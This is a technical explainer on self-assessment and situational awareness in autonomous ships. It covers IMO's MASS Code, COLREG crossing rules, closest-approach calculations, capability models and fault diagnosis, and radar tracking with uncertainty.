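# Self-assessment and situational awareness in autonomous ships

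## What an autonomous ship has to know in order to sail safely

An autonomous ship is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate without human interaction. This definition follows the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a non-mandatory code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, that governments may apply from 1 July 2026. Autonomy in this sense applies to particular functions. Software may steer and avoid collisions while engineers on board look after the machinery, and this division may change between the open sea and the approach to a port. A ship counts as a MASS if autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do; extra automation alone is not enough. The wording does not make clear whether an ordinary autopilot meets this test.

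IMO distinguishes four sub-functions of navigation: planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Software or a remote operator may perform any or all of them. Engineers call the ship whose control system they are describing "own ship" and any other vessel it is tracking a "target vessel".

### Who supervises the ship

Under IMO's code, every autonomous ship has a human master, who may be on board or in a remote operations centre. The centre is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. If anyone is on board, the master must be on board too. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. Staff at the centre need qualifications at least equal to those of seagoing officers. Whoever has control of navigation must be able to override the software immediately.

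Most other vessels in the area will have people at the helm. In 2022, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues wrote in *Constructing Knowledge Maps for Situation Awareness of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that they expected crewed, remotely operated and fully autonomous ships to share the same waters. They worried that software and a human officer might interpret the same encounter differently and each act sensibly on their own interpretation.

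### What the sensors supply

Radar sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echoes, which gives the distance and direction of whatever reflected them, in darkness and fog as well as by day. Sailors have long known its weaknesses, which appear in COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (reprinted in the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Navigation Rules*, 2026). Rough seas and bad weather interfere with detection, and radar may miss small vessels, ice and other floating objects until they are too near.

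Cameras can show a vessel's type, its lights and which way its bow points, which a radar echo cannot. They need clear air, and a single camera measures direction much better than distance. Ships also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). AIS covers only vessels with a working transmitter, and a receiver cannot verify the values from the message alone.

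Satellite positioning gives the ship's location and its speed over the ground, and a compass gives its heading. The electronic chart supplies depths and coastlines, as well as boundaries that no sensor could detect because they exist only on the chart, such as the edges of a fairway or an anchorage. Rule 5 of COLREG requires a look-out by sight, hearing and all other available means, so a ship with nobody on the bridge also needs microphones.

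### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

To sail safely, an autonomous ship has to interpret its sensor readings. The usual account of how this works comes from the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, who defined situational awareness in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, starts from her definition and distinguishes three levels in it. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the environment within some stretch of time and space, level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their status into the near future. At sea, a ship might detect a radar echo to the north-west (level 1), conclude that the echo is a cargo ship crossing from the left (level 2), and estimate that the cargo ship will pass close by in about a quarter of an hour (level 3).

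In the scheme that Song and colleagues built for autonomous ships, the results of projection feed back into comprehension, so the levels of situational awareness do not run strictly in order. Under the collision rules, for example, the crossing rule applies only when there is a risk of collision, so a control system has to project the two ships' tracks before it can classify the encounter.

The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situational awareness predicted performance, in military aviation among other fields. Because this evidence is about human operators, it gives good reason to care whether the person in the remote operations centre understands what is going on, but much weaker reason to think that software organised on the model's three levels will navigate well.

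IMO's MASS Code keeps Endsley's three levels of situational awareness but widens the first from elements in the environment to include "the condition of all relevant systems", whatever mode the ship is operating in. A ship whose radar has lost half its range, or whose rudder responds slowly, lacks situational awareness in this sense if the control system has not registered the fault, however well it tracks the traffic. Under the code, navigation software should likewise take the system's own capability into account as it continuously analyses the situation and predicts what comes next.

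Seafarers have long relied on knowledge of their own ship and its equipment. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) reproduces the watchkeeping chapter of the STCW Code, the international standard for seafarers' training and watchkeeping. The chapter requires the officer of the watch to know the ship's handling characteristics, including its stopping distances, and to take account of the operating limits of the navigational equipment. In interviews that Song and colleagues used for their own scheme, the information operators need while piloting a ship included the status of the ship and its equipment, along with traffic and weather. On an autonomous ship, however, somebody has to write this knowledge down in a form that software can use and keep up to date.

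### The machine's awareness and the operator's

"Situational awareness" can now mean either the estimates that the control system holds in memory or what a person in the remote operations centre believes about the ship. IMO uses the term for both, requiring it of the navigation system and of any master who is about to take command. The system's estimates and the person's beliefs can differ. For example, when a tug is towing a barge on a long line, an operator watching the camera picture sees one tow, with a cable that nobody should cross, but the software may register two separate vessels with enough room to pass between them. Conversely, the software may have tracked a small boat for ten minutes that the operator has not noticed.

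The National Academies committee considered such mismatches a significant risk because people and machines use different sensors to gather information and different models to interpret it. It said that both need a model of the world, of themselves and of each other. A machine's model of itself covers its performance and limitations, and the machine can use it to alert a person or to attach accurate confidence levels to its outputs. The committee called this "AI self-awareness" and noted that the term does not imply consciousness. In 2022 it listed whether such self-awareness improves hand-offs to people as an open question.

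Thomas and Parkin, engineers at L3Harris, a defence company that builds small autonomous vessels, defined consciousness as "the state of being aware of and responsive to one's surroundings" in their 2020 conference paper *Consciousness in Autonomous Systems*. A machine can meet this definition without inner experience. It has to take in data from diverse sources, turn each set into useful information and filter out the noise, combine the results into situational awareness, and then evaluate the best course of action. These steps are close to Endsley's scheme, with a decision added at the end. The definition mentions only surroundings, so a vessel could satisfy it even if its control system had no information about a failing engine.

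Thomas and Parkin wanted the machine to show the operator its internal picture, including how uncertain it is, because an alert based on statistical evidence can look arbitrary to someone who sees only the alert. They drew on company experience from more than 2,000 days of testing on the water, in which operators trusted machines readily, perhaps too readily. But showing uncertainty won't necessarily correct this. They describe experiments by Chen and colleagues in which people trusted a decision aid more when it communicated its uncertainty, but did not trust an autonomous team member more when it did the same.

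### A crossing encounter

Suppose an autonomous cargo ship is heading north at 10 knots (nautical miles per hour, where a nautical mile is 1,852 metres) in clear daylight and open water. A target vessel is about 4.4 nautical miles away, 3.2 to the west and 3.0 to the north, and is heading east at 10 knots. Both are ordinary power-driven vessels.

An autonomous ship must first determine whether there is a risk of collision. Under Rule 7 of COLREG, the risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not change appreciably. Here the target's bearing changes very little, from 313 to 311 degrees in ten minutes, while the distance shrinks to 2.0 nautical miles. Rule 7 also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, particularly from radar, and requires a vessel to treat the risk as real if there is any doubt.

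A control system can get a more exact answer from two quantities. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the two vessels will reach if both hold course and speed, and the time to it is the TCPA. Let r be the position of the target relative to own ship, and v the velocity of the target minus the velocity of own ship. After a time t the separation is r + vt. Its square is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|², which is smallest where its derivative with respect to t is zero. This gives

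TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, r = (−3.2, 3.0) nautical miles and v = (10, 0) − (0, 10) = (10, −10) knots. This gives r·v = −62 and |v|² = 200, so the TCPA is 0.31 hours, or 18.6 minutes. At that moment the target is at (−0.1, −0.1), just behind own ship and to its left, 0.14 nautical miles away. That is about 260 metres, less than the length of many container ships. A negative TCPA would mean the vessels were already moving apart.

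Under Rule 15, when two power-driven vessels are crossing with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and should avoid crossing ahead if circumstances allow. The target faces east and own ship is to its south-east, which is its starboard side, so the target must give way. In the standard terms, which Briggs and Hamblen, judges of the UK Supreme Court, use in a collision judgment, the target is the "give-way vessel" and own ship is the "stand-on vessel". Both questions before the court in that case were about how the crossing rules apply, so deciding which vessel must give way is not always as easy as it is here.

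Under Rule 8, a vessel should take avoiding action in ample time, make it large enough for the other vessel to notice, and avoid a series of small alterations. If the target turned 40 degrees to starboard after six minutes, the CPA would grow from 0.14 to about 1.15 nautical miles, and own ship's radar would soon show the change. Thomas and Parkin point out that software can violate the same principle. A navigation system that changes direction at every sensor update looks indecisive to people on other vessels, who cannot tell what it will do.

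Rule 17 sets out own ship's duties, which change as the encounter develops. At first, own ship must keep its course and speed. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the target is not taking appropriate action, but it should then not turn to port (left), towards the target, if circumstances allow. When the vessels are so close that the target alone can no longer prevent a collision, own ship must do whatever will best help to avoid one. NOAA's text of the rule specifies no distances or times for these stages.

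### What the control system must represent

To handle even this simple encounter, the control system must represent itself, its surroundings, the reactions of other vessels, and what has typically happened in such situations before.

An autonomous ship needs to know its own condition even when it is only going straight ahead, though this need is easy to underrate. Suppose a blocked fuel filter has cut the ship's speed to 9.4 knots, but the software still projects its course at 10 knots. The computed closest point of approach (CPA) is still 0.14 nautical miles, while the true one is about ten metres. Satellite positioning would reveal this error quickly. A loss of turning ability is worse, since it may stay hidden until the ship has to turn.

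The ship has to know its surroundings, including the target's position and motion and the possible errors in both. If the target's estimated course is 090 degrees but its true course is 085, the distance at the closest point of approach drops to 0.05 nautical miles; at 095 degrees it is 0.33. The ship also has to know about anything that limits its options, such as shallow water to starboard, the side to which it would probably have to turn.

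The software also has to estimate whether and when the target will turn. The CPA formula assumes that neither vessel will manoeuvre, but Rule 15 requires the target to manoeuvre, so the projection is wrong if the target obeys the rule. COLREG alone is a poor guide to what the target will do. Song and colleagues note that pleasure craft may stray into a ship's path in ways that software relying only on the rules cannot interpret.

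Past events help a ship estimate whether another vessel will give way. If most vessels that gave way in these waters began to turn at three miles, a target still holding her course at two miles probably won't give way. On a crewed bridge, officers form such expectations from experience, which the STCW standard has the master consider when deciding who stands the watch. Software needs records of past events to make the same estimate.

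### What an officer does when in doubt

None of the four representations will be complete, and at some point in the encounter it may be unclear whether the target is late to act or will not act at all. Under the STCW text published by the Australian Maritime Safety Authority, human watchkeepers must notify their superior "without any hesitation when in any doubt" about what safety requires them to do. A second provision lists when the officer of the watch must call the master immediately. Some triggers are outside the ship, such as poor visibility or worrying movements by other vessels. Others are problems with the ship itself, including difficulty in keeping course and breakdowns of the steering gear or essential navigational equipment. The list ends with any other emergency, "or if in any doubt".

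Under COLREG, an officer who is unsure whether a risk of collision exists must assume that it does, and can do so without help. This standard instead has the officer call someone when unsure what to do, but the officer must still act immediately if the ship's safety demands it.

The rule is the natural model for an autonomous ship that defers to a person, but it has to be adapted. An officer can feel uneasy about a target without quantifying the feeling. For a control system, designers have to define doubt as something the software can compute, and decide beforehand how much of it warrants a call. And while the master of a conventional ship can come up to the bridge and look out of the window, the master of an uncrewed ship may be hundreds of miles away, with only the data that the ship transmits.

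## How the ship models its own capability

An autonomous ship's capability model is a stored and updated description of how the ship can currently move, sense and communicate. It replaces the watch officer's knowledge of how the ship handles.

The model distinguishes the ship's state, capability and health. State is where the ship is and how it is moving, for example heading north at 10 knots. Capability is what the ship could do next from that state, such as turn at up to 1 degree per second or stop within a certain distance. Health is the condition of the pumps, rudder, engine, sensors and radio link. Neither state nor health is enough to determine capability. A ship on a steady course may have lost most of its steering. If one of two steering pumps fails, the rudder may still reach its full angle, only more slowly, and the effect on a turn depends on the ship's speed and loading. The motion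 model connects the condition of the parts to the motion of the whole ship.

### The equation of motion

Most research on autonomous vessels uses a form of Newton's second law that the Norwegian engineer Thor Fossen developed for marine craft. For a ship moving on a flat surface it reads

M·ν̇ + C(ν)·ν + D(ν)·ν = τ + τ_env

Here ν stands for forward speed u, sideways speed v and turn rate r, and ν̇ for their rates of change. Each term consists of two forces and a turning moment. The model leaves out rolling, pitching and heaving.

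M is inertia. It includes the ship's mass and "added mass", because a hull that speeds up also has to speed up some of the surrounding water. *Constraint-Unified MPC for Over-Actuated Surface Vehicles with Post-Detection Fault Reconfiguration* (Burmester, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a craft that ETH Zürich built for floating performances. It weighs 30 kilograms but accelerates forwards as if it weighed 42.

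C holds the Coriolis and centripetal terms, which appear because u and v are measured along the ship's own axes, and these axes rotate when the ship turns. A ship moving at 10 knots and turning at 1 degree per second needs a sideways acceleration of about 0.09 metres per second squared to follow its curve. For a ship of 20,000 tonnes, that takes a force of 1.8 million newtons, most of which has to come from water pressing on the hull.

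D is damping, the resistance of the water. At low speed it grows roughly in proportion to speed, and at higher speed a quadratic term dominates. The water resists the Zürich craft with 65 newtons for every metre per second of speed. Two of its thrusters push fore and aft with at most 25 newtons each, so its top speed is 50/65, or 0.77 metres per second.

The control forces τ come from propellers, rudders and thrusters, each with a maximum force and a maximum rate of change. A rudder steers by deflecting the water that flows past it, so a ship loses steering as it slows down. The last term, τ_env, covers wind and waves. Some models calculate the wind force from wind sensor readings and the area of the ship above the waterline. Others, such as the vessel model in *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (2024), lump wind and waves into one disturbance.

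### Finding the numbers for one ship

The equation has the same form for a kayak and a tanker, and only the coefficients tie it to a particular hull. Engineers usually find them from recorded manoeuvres, by searching for the values that make a simulation best match the recording. *Solgenia* (2025), a paper about the research vessel of that name, fits a model with 33 parameters. An earlier mismatch between model and vessel had limited the controller's performance. The fit minimises the squared difference between measured and simulated motion, which gives the most likely values if the measurement errors are independent and Gaussian. A penalty discourages extreme values, and constraints enforce the known signs of parameters.

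A model can fit a trial well and still have the wrong coefficients. In a zig-zag trial, a ship's sideways drift and turn rate rise and fall almost together, so it's impossible to tell from the recording how much of the resistance comes from each. Several sets of coefficients may fit the zig-zag equally well but predict different results for a hard turn at another speed. *Regularized Machine Learning for System Identification of Ship Free-Running Manoeuvres* (2026) applies penalties to the coefficients in this kind of fitting, using manoeuvres from flow simulations. For Japan's MEGURI2040 programme on fully autonomous ships, *Interpretable Data-Driven Ship Dynamics Model* (2025) keeps the physical equation and optimises its parameters, so engineers can still interpret each one.

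The right coefficients also change during a voyage, so the control system has to keep correcting them at sea. Cargo makes the ship heavier, which lengthens its stopping distance, and sinks the hull deeper, which increases added mass and drag. An empty ship responds faster but exposes more of its side to the wind, and its propeller and rudder may sit partly out of the water. In shallow water, the restricted flow under the keel makes the ship slow down, settle lower and turn in a wider circle. Wind may help a turn to one side and resist a turn to the other.

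A simple steering model shows how such a correction works. Suppose a rudder angle δ produces a steady turn rate r = Kδ, and own ship's K is 0.05 per second, so that 20 degrees of rudder gives 1 degree per second. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for this task, corrects its estimate K̂ after each measurement in proportion to the prediction error:

K̂_new = K̂ + L(r − K̂δ), with L = Pδ/(Pδ² + σ²)

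P is the variance of the current estimate, K̂, and σ² is the variance of the turn-rate measurement. In this example, the standard deviations are 0.01 per second for K̂ and 0.1 degrees per second for the measurement. A steering fault cuts the turn rate at 20 degrees of rudder to 0.25 degrees per second. The prediction error is then −0.75 degrees per second and L is 0.04, so one update lowers the estimate from 0.05 to 0.02 per second, most of the way to the true value of 0.0125.

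If the ship is going straight and makes only 2-degree rudder corrections, the same fault causes an error of 0.075. This is smaller than the measurement noise, so the estimate hardly changes. When the rudder is amidships, δ is zero, and therefore so is L, and the filter gets no information about the fault.

### From prediction error to fault

Engineers call the difference between measured and predicted behaviour a residual. In fault diagnosis, the control system first checks whether the residual exceeds a threshold (detection). It then identifies the faulty component (isolation) and estimates how much of that component's function remains.

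A fixed threshold wide enough to avoid false alarms in a gale will miss a weak thruster in a calm. Tsolakis, Ferranti and Reppa (2024) use an adaptive threshold in *Active Thruster Fault Diagnosis for an Overactuated Autonomous Surface Vessel*. When several thrusters contribute to the same motion, a residual may be consistent with a fault in more than one of them. After detecting a fault, their system therefore changes which thrusters it uses, so that particular thrusters no longer affect parts of the motion, and checks which residuals persist. They tested this in simulated traffic where the vessel had to avoid a collision. In an earlier simulation, the method in *Fault-Tolerant Control Allocation* (2013) identified a gradually weakening thruster on a five-thruster ship and shifted its work to the others.

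Some evidence comes from real vehicles, though underwater ones. *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (2026) estimates the total disturbance and subtracts a learned statistical model of whatever the motion equation leaves out. The difference is the residual, and each thruster has its own test statistic. In two runs, while an operator drove the vehicle by joystick, the researchers completely disabled a different thruster each time. Both times, the method identified the right thruster and correctly estimated that it had no effectiveness left. The method assumes a single fault. This assumption matters because, as *MCE-based Direct FTC Method for Dynamic Positioning of Underwater Vehicles* (2025) points out, three simultaneous thruster faults can be indistinguishable, in principle, from a fault in the one remaining thruster.

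Another approach replaces the equation with a learned "digital twin", a model that runs alongside the ship on live data. In *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025) trained a neural network on normal voyages to predict a vessel's states over the next 60 seconds from the last 60. A second network compresses the predicted states and reconstructs them. Because it was also trained only on normal data, it reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so a large reconstruction error serves as a warning.

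With noisy sensors on four simulated vessels, an abnormal state got a higher warning score than a normal one in 94 to 99.6 percent of comparisons. But on one of them, the Mariner, an alarm tuned to catch 95 percent of abnormal states also flagged 8 to 17 percent of normal ones. With one state per second, this could mean five to ten false alarms a minute unless designers filter them. False alarms also increased in sharp turns on two of the vessels. To imitate steering trouble, the researchers used rudder angles of 40 to 50 degrees, where training had stopped at 30. This tests whether the twin detects unfamiliar steering, but not whether it detects a rudder that fails to respond. Isaku and colleagues also describe work by Hasan and colleagues, whose digital twins keep a physical model and estimate its parameters with an adaptive Kalman filter to diagnose faults.

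### Reporting the lost function

When a steering pump fails, the navigation software needs the ship's new turn rate, such as 0.25 degrees per second, and the failure message itself is of little use.

In 2021, Dittmann and colleagues in Denmark proposed a supervisor that splits the work of running an autonomous ship into the roles of navigator, engineer and captain. With a similar division on own ship, the engineer module would diagnose the pump failure and convert it into a lower limit on the turn rate. The navigator module would plan manoeuvres within that limit, and the captain module would decide whether the voyage can continue or a person should take over. Developers could then replace the pump model without changing the collision avoidance. However, the navigator module needs specific information from the engineer module. If it receives only a "steering degraded" flag, it can't calculate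 whether a turn will take one minute or four.

Burmester and colleagues tested two control systems on Lake Zürich by having each steer a four-thruster craft around a 10-metre square. Both systems received the same flag when a thruster went dead, and both redistributed the work among the others. The first chose the thruster commands in a single optimisation that included every thruster's limits. In the second, a tracker calculated a total force without regard to those limits, and a later stage reduced it to what the thrusters could deliver. With all thrusters working, the two performed about equally well, with typical errors of 4.3 and 4.7 centimetres. With the front thruster dead, the first stayed within 23 centimetres of the path, while the second strayed by almost 10 metres. There was only one pair of runs per condition, but with the thruster dead, the second system's typical error was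 about fifty times the first's.

The better system kept its position more accurately by letting its heading drift. Drag at the test speed of 0.5 metres per second is 32.5 newtons, and a single thruster gives at most 25, so the craft can't hold this speed bow first when one of its two fore-and-aft thrusters fails. It travelled partly sideways instead, with a typical heading error of 56 degrees. A cargo ship with one propeller and one rudder can't do this. When two thrusters failed together, even the better system had a typical position error of 2.7 metres, which fell to 1.25 metres once the engineers let it ignore heading altogether. In four runs, the fault flag arrived about two seconds after a single thruster failed, yet the craft was never more than 30 centimetres off. But this craft is light and can correct itself quickly, whereas ships have little scope for rapid correction because of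 their large inertia and slow response, as *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) notes.

*LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes a vehicle's route plan to account for a steering fault. After a fault in the lower rudder, a large language model proposed a new route, and a conventional program checked it against the area's boundaries, the speed limits and the minimum turning radius with a damaged rudder. In a lake trial, the system widened the turns from 4 metres to 12 and cut the speed from 2 knots to 1, which together reduced the required turn rate to one sixth. The vehicle completed its mission. However, the plan passed every check at the first attempt, so the trial doesn't show how the system responds when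 the language model proposes something the vehicle can't do.

### The Leuven body model

*Dynamic Semantic World Models and Increased Situational Awareness*, a paper by a group at KU Leuven in Belgium, describes in detail one form a capability model can take in software. It calls this the "body model" and separates it from the map, which describes the surroundings. In earlier trials on the water, the group had found many decisions written into the program code, where they were hard to inspect or change.

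The vessel, the Cogge, is a scale model of an unmanned inland cargo vessel and has satellite positioning, motion sensors, a laser scanner and cameras. Its body model has entries for the hull, hydrodynamics, actuation, sensors and communication. The model gives numbers with units and reference frames so that another vessel or a remote operator can interpret them.

The hydrodynamics entry contains the equation of motion and conditions on its use. Below 0.5 metres per second the software applies only linear damping, because at such speeds the model is very sensitive to nonlinear damping and stops behaving like the real vessel. The entry also records whether the model includes wind. Two fitted curves, one for braking with reverse thrust and one for coasting, give the distance the Cogge needs to stop from any speed.

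The group ran seven experiments, all in simulation, because the software on the real vessel could not yet use the models:

1. Uncertainty in position and heading set the size of a zone around the hull.
2. Two more zones showed the braking and coasting distances at the current speed.
3. Gusts of 10 metres per second pushed the vessel several metres without any thrust, and the zones grew when a person marked the motion model as lacking wind.
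4. A zone along the channel banks marked where the vessel should look for obstacles.
5. The software tracked the nearest point on the shore. When the braking zone touched the shore, the vessel almost hit it, and only the added safety margin prevented contact.
6. An approaching vessel triggered a shift into a side lane.
7. The vessel met two others near a bridge, one with AIS and one without. It stayed in its side lane after the second because a lane change takes about 25 metres and the channel was about to narrow.

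These demonstrations show that stored properties of the vessel can shape its behaviour, but the group did not compare the results with a system that lacks the body model. None of the experiments involves a fault, although the group wants monitoring software to identify mechanical failures. In the third experiment, a person ticked the box for missing wind, but a self-assessing ship would have to work that out itself.

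### Levels of self-awareness

How much of this does a given vessel need? In 2015 the Alliance for Coastal Technologies (ACT), a US partnership, held a workshop on small autonomous vessels. In ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report*, Val Schmidt of the University of New Hampshire proposed five levels of autonomy and described the self-awareness that belongs to each:

1. Under remote piloting, the vessel sends its position, speed and perhaps battery voltage to an operator, and needn't keep a record.
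2. With basic autonomy it logs its condition and raises an alarm at fixed limits, such as low fuel or overheating.
3. With intermediate autonomy it runs models of its own performance on live sensor data. It might know its turning radius, or predict from its fuel consumption whether it can finish the mission.
4. With advanced autonomy it tests those models, for example by comparing each rudder movement with the expected change of heading. When they disagree it warns people, compensates or switches to a backup.
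5. At the planning level, self-awareness merges with navigation and sensor control, and the vessel can rewrite its whole mission around its fuel, its condition and the obstacles it meets.

The fault diagnosis described above begins at level 4. ACT warns that without levels 3 and 4, a vessel can't tell its operators that its propulsion is fouled, that it has snagged fishing gear, or that its navigation system has switched from measured to estimated positions. A single vessel may mix levels, and it can drop to a lower one when something breaks and then need closer supervision. The scheme is meant to help buyers, builders and operators discuss risk. The workshop's field demonstrations were about surveying, so they didn't test whether the levels predict safety.

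### What a steering fault costs in the crossing encounter

Suppose the target in the crossing encounter fails to give way, and own ship, still making 10 knots, turns 60 degrees to starboard to move 0.5 nautical miles to the right of its track. How long does it take to move that far?

Let V be the speed, θ the turn angle, ω the turn rate and d the sideways distance. The turn lasts θ/ω and follows an arc of radius V/ω, which carries the ship sideways by (V/ω)(1 − cos θ). It covers the rest of d at a sideways speed of V sin θ. With angles in radians, the total time simplifies to

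t = d/(V sin θ) + (θ − tan(θ/2))/ω

| | Healthy steering (1° per second) | Steering fault (0.25° per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the turn | 1.0 min | 4.0 min |
| Sideways distance gained in the turn | 0.08 nautical miles | 0.32 nautical miles |
| Time for the remaining distance | 2.9 min | 1.3 min |
| Total time | 3.9 min | 5.3 min |
| Distance covered northwards | 0.38 nautical miles | 0.66 nautical miles |

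Turning four times slower adds only 1.3 minutes, because the ship already moves sideways during the long turn. But the ship also travels much further forward, which would matter if there were shallow water or another vessel ahead.

To be 0.5 nautical miles off its track by the original time of closest approach, at 18.6 minutes, own ship must start turning by 14.7 minutes when its steering is healthy and by 13.3 minutes when it has the fault. Starting at those times gives a closest approach of about 0.54 nautical miles in either case. If the steering has the fault but the capability model still uses the healthy turn rate, own ship waits until 14.7 minutes and the target passes at 0.39 nautical miles. The model also overestimates how long the ship can wait for human help.

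The calculation assumes that the ship reaches its full turn rate at once, keeps its speed, doesn't skid sideways, and meets no wind or current. It also assumes that the target holds its course and speed. Real ships take time to start turning and lose speed as they turn, so both manoeuvres would usually take longer.

### Faults that stay hidden

If the steering fails on a calm, straight leg before the target appears, the filter gets almost no useful data for updating its estimate, so the stored turn rate stays at 1 degree per second.

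Automatic control can also mask a fault. In the simulations in *MCE-based Direct FTC Method for Dynamic Positioning of Underwater Vehicles*, an underwater vehicle holds its position while thrusters fail. The fault signal, which combines position and heading errors, spikes at each failure and then falls as the controller compensates. A monitor that checks only the position a minute later would miss the failure. The controller's commands are a better indicator of such faults. If an autopilot needs 8 degrees of rudder in waves where 2 used to be enough, the steering has become weaker even if the ship stays on its heading.

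The ship could also test itself by moving the rudder and measuring the response. Tsolakis and colleagues describe a method by Baldini and colleagues that adds a small oscillating input to an underwater vehicle's controls to tell actuator faults from other disturbances. In the crossing encounter, though, own ship must hold its course and speed, and changing heading for a test might mislead the target, so it would have to run the test before any risk of collision arises.

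When a capability estimate is wrong but its standard deviation is small, the Kalman filter corrects it slowly, even after the turn begins. Suppose that, after weeks of good agreement, the standard deviation for K has shrunk from 0.01 to 0.001. The first measurement after the fault then moves the estimate only from 0.05 to 0.0486. Reaching 0.02 takes 100 measurements, compared with one when the standard deviation was 0.01. At one measurement per second, own ship would be well into its turn by then.

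The control system can guard against this by dividing each prediction error by the filter's expected error and treating the model as unreliable when the ratio is large. The first error after the fault is 3.4 times the expected size in the cautious filter and 7.4 times in the overconfident one, so this rule would catch the overconfident filter more easily. Designers can also stop the variance from shrinking too far by assuming that K drifts a little all the time.

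This safeguard detects that something is wrong, but the model may still identify the wrong cause. *Tracking Error Based Fault Tolerant Scheme for Marine Vehicles with Thruster Redundancy* (2025) detects faults from deviations from the planned path, but the method would need changes to handle a sea current, which also pushes a healthy vessel off its path. Own ship has the same problem if satellite positioning shows 9.4 knots where the model predicts 10. A blocked fuel filter or a 0.6-knot current against the bow could explain the difference. A blocked filter means the engine has lost power that the ship may need later, while a current leaves the ship's capability intact. A log that measures speed through the water can distinguish the two if it is working.

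## How the ship perceives its surroundings and measures its doubt

The closest-approach calculation in the crossing encounter used a target vessel 4.4 nautical miles away, heading east at 10 knots. No sensor supplies these figures without error. Software called the tracker estimates them from sensor readings. It keeps a track for each target, consisting of an estimated position and velocity and a measure of how wrong the estimate may be.

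### From echoes to detections

A radar divides the surrounding sea into cells by distance and direction and measures the strength of the echo from each cell. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the resolution of X-band radar, the sharper of the two usual marine types, as 1 to 15 metres in distance and 0.5 to 1 degree in direction. One degree spans about 140 metres at 4.4 nautical miles, so radar locates a distant target much more precisely along the line of sight than across it.

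*A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (Herrmann, García-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) describes every step in turning echoes into tracks for a radar on the shore of the Trondheim Fjord in Norway. One sweep takes 2.5 seconds and covers about 1.5 million cells. The software first masks every cell that returned a strong echo in most of a large set of older recordings. This mask removes the land, but also buoys. A moving ship can't reuse such a mask, so it has to work out from the chart which echoes are land. In the shore system, a detector then marks cells that stand out from their neighbours, and a clustering step merges adjacent marked cells because one vessel usually fills several.

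The detector needs a threshold. If each of the 1.5 million cells has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, each sweep will produce one or two false detections. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it will produce about 150. A higher threshold reduces false detections but misses more small boats.

Herrmann and colleagues run two trackers in parallel. A conventional one handles the strong echoes of ferries and cargo ships. The other processes raw echo strengths over many sweeps before registering a target, because a faint echo that moves at a steady, plausible speed is better evidence than a single faint echo. One of their test targets was a 4.7-metre boat with a low, non-metallic hull, whose echo came mainly from the outboard engine and the two people on board. They report robust tracking, but the data cover only about ten minutes in light to moderate wind, so they don't show how well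 the method works in rough seas.

### From detections to tracks

After each sweep, the tracker has to decide which detection belongs to which target. This step is association. The tracker predicts where each target should now be and measures how far each detection lies from the prediction, in units of the expected error:

d² = δᵀS⁻¹δ

Here δ is the vector of differences, for example in position and speed, and S is their covariance matrix. For a single coordinate, d is the difference divided by its standard deviation. The tracker discards pairs with d above a limit, often 3, and chooses the set of remaining pairs with the smallest total distance.

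A Kalman filter, the same tool that corrected the rudder coefficient, then updates the track. It predicts the target's motion, usually by assuming constant velocity with small random accelerations, and moves the prediction towards the new detection.

Alongside each estimate, the filter keeps a covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the expected squared errors in position and velocity, and its other entries describe how these errors go together. If the position error along one axis has a standard deviation of σ_p, the velocity error has σ_v and the covariance between them is c, the variance of the projected position after a time t is

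σ_p² + 2tc + t²σ_v²

If σ_p is 20 metres, σ_v is 0.5 knots and c is zero, the velocity error produces 287 metres of position error by the time of closest approach, 18.6 minutes later. The original 20 metres adds almost nothing to this. Because the error is larger than the computed closest approach of 260 metres, even a tracker that locates the target to within a ship's length can't yet determine on which side of own ship it will pass.

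### Whether anything is there

A track also carries an existence probability, the probability that it follows a real object and not a run of wave echoes. Each detection near the predicted position raises this probability, and raises it more where false detections are rare. Each miss lowers it. If r is the existence probability and P_D the chance of detecting a real target in one sweep, Bayes' rule gives after a miss

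r_new = r(1 − P_D)/(1 − r·P_D)

The value of P_D strongly affects how long a tracker keeps a small boat in waves. Suppose radar detects the boat in 40 percent of sweeps, so P_D is 0.4, and r starts at 0.9. After five misses in a row, r falls to 0.41, and many trackers would already have dropped the boat. But the formula treats the misses as independent. If a swell hides the boat for several sweeps in a row, five misses are hardly more informative than one, and 0.41 is far too low. Setting P_D to 0.1 would keep r at 0.84 after the same five misses, but tracks that started from wave echoes would survive just as long.

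In *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup*, Larsen and Mathiassen (2026) measured the effect of a wrong P_D. Their uncrewed vessel carried a radar that updated 0.8 times a second and reached 1,600 metres, and a lidar (a laser scanner) that updated ten times a second but reached only 80 metres. One of their trackers used a P_D of 0.4 for both sensors everywhere, so for a vessel a kilometre away, it counted every lidar scan as a miss, about twelve between radar sweeps. Under the formula above, these misses would cut an existence probability of 0.99 to 0.18 before the radar could confirm the target again.

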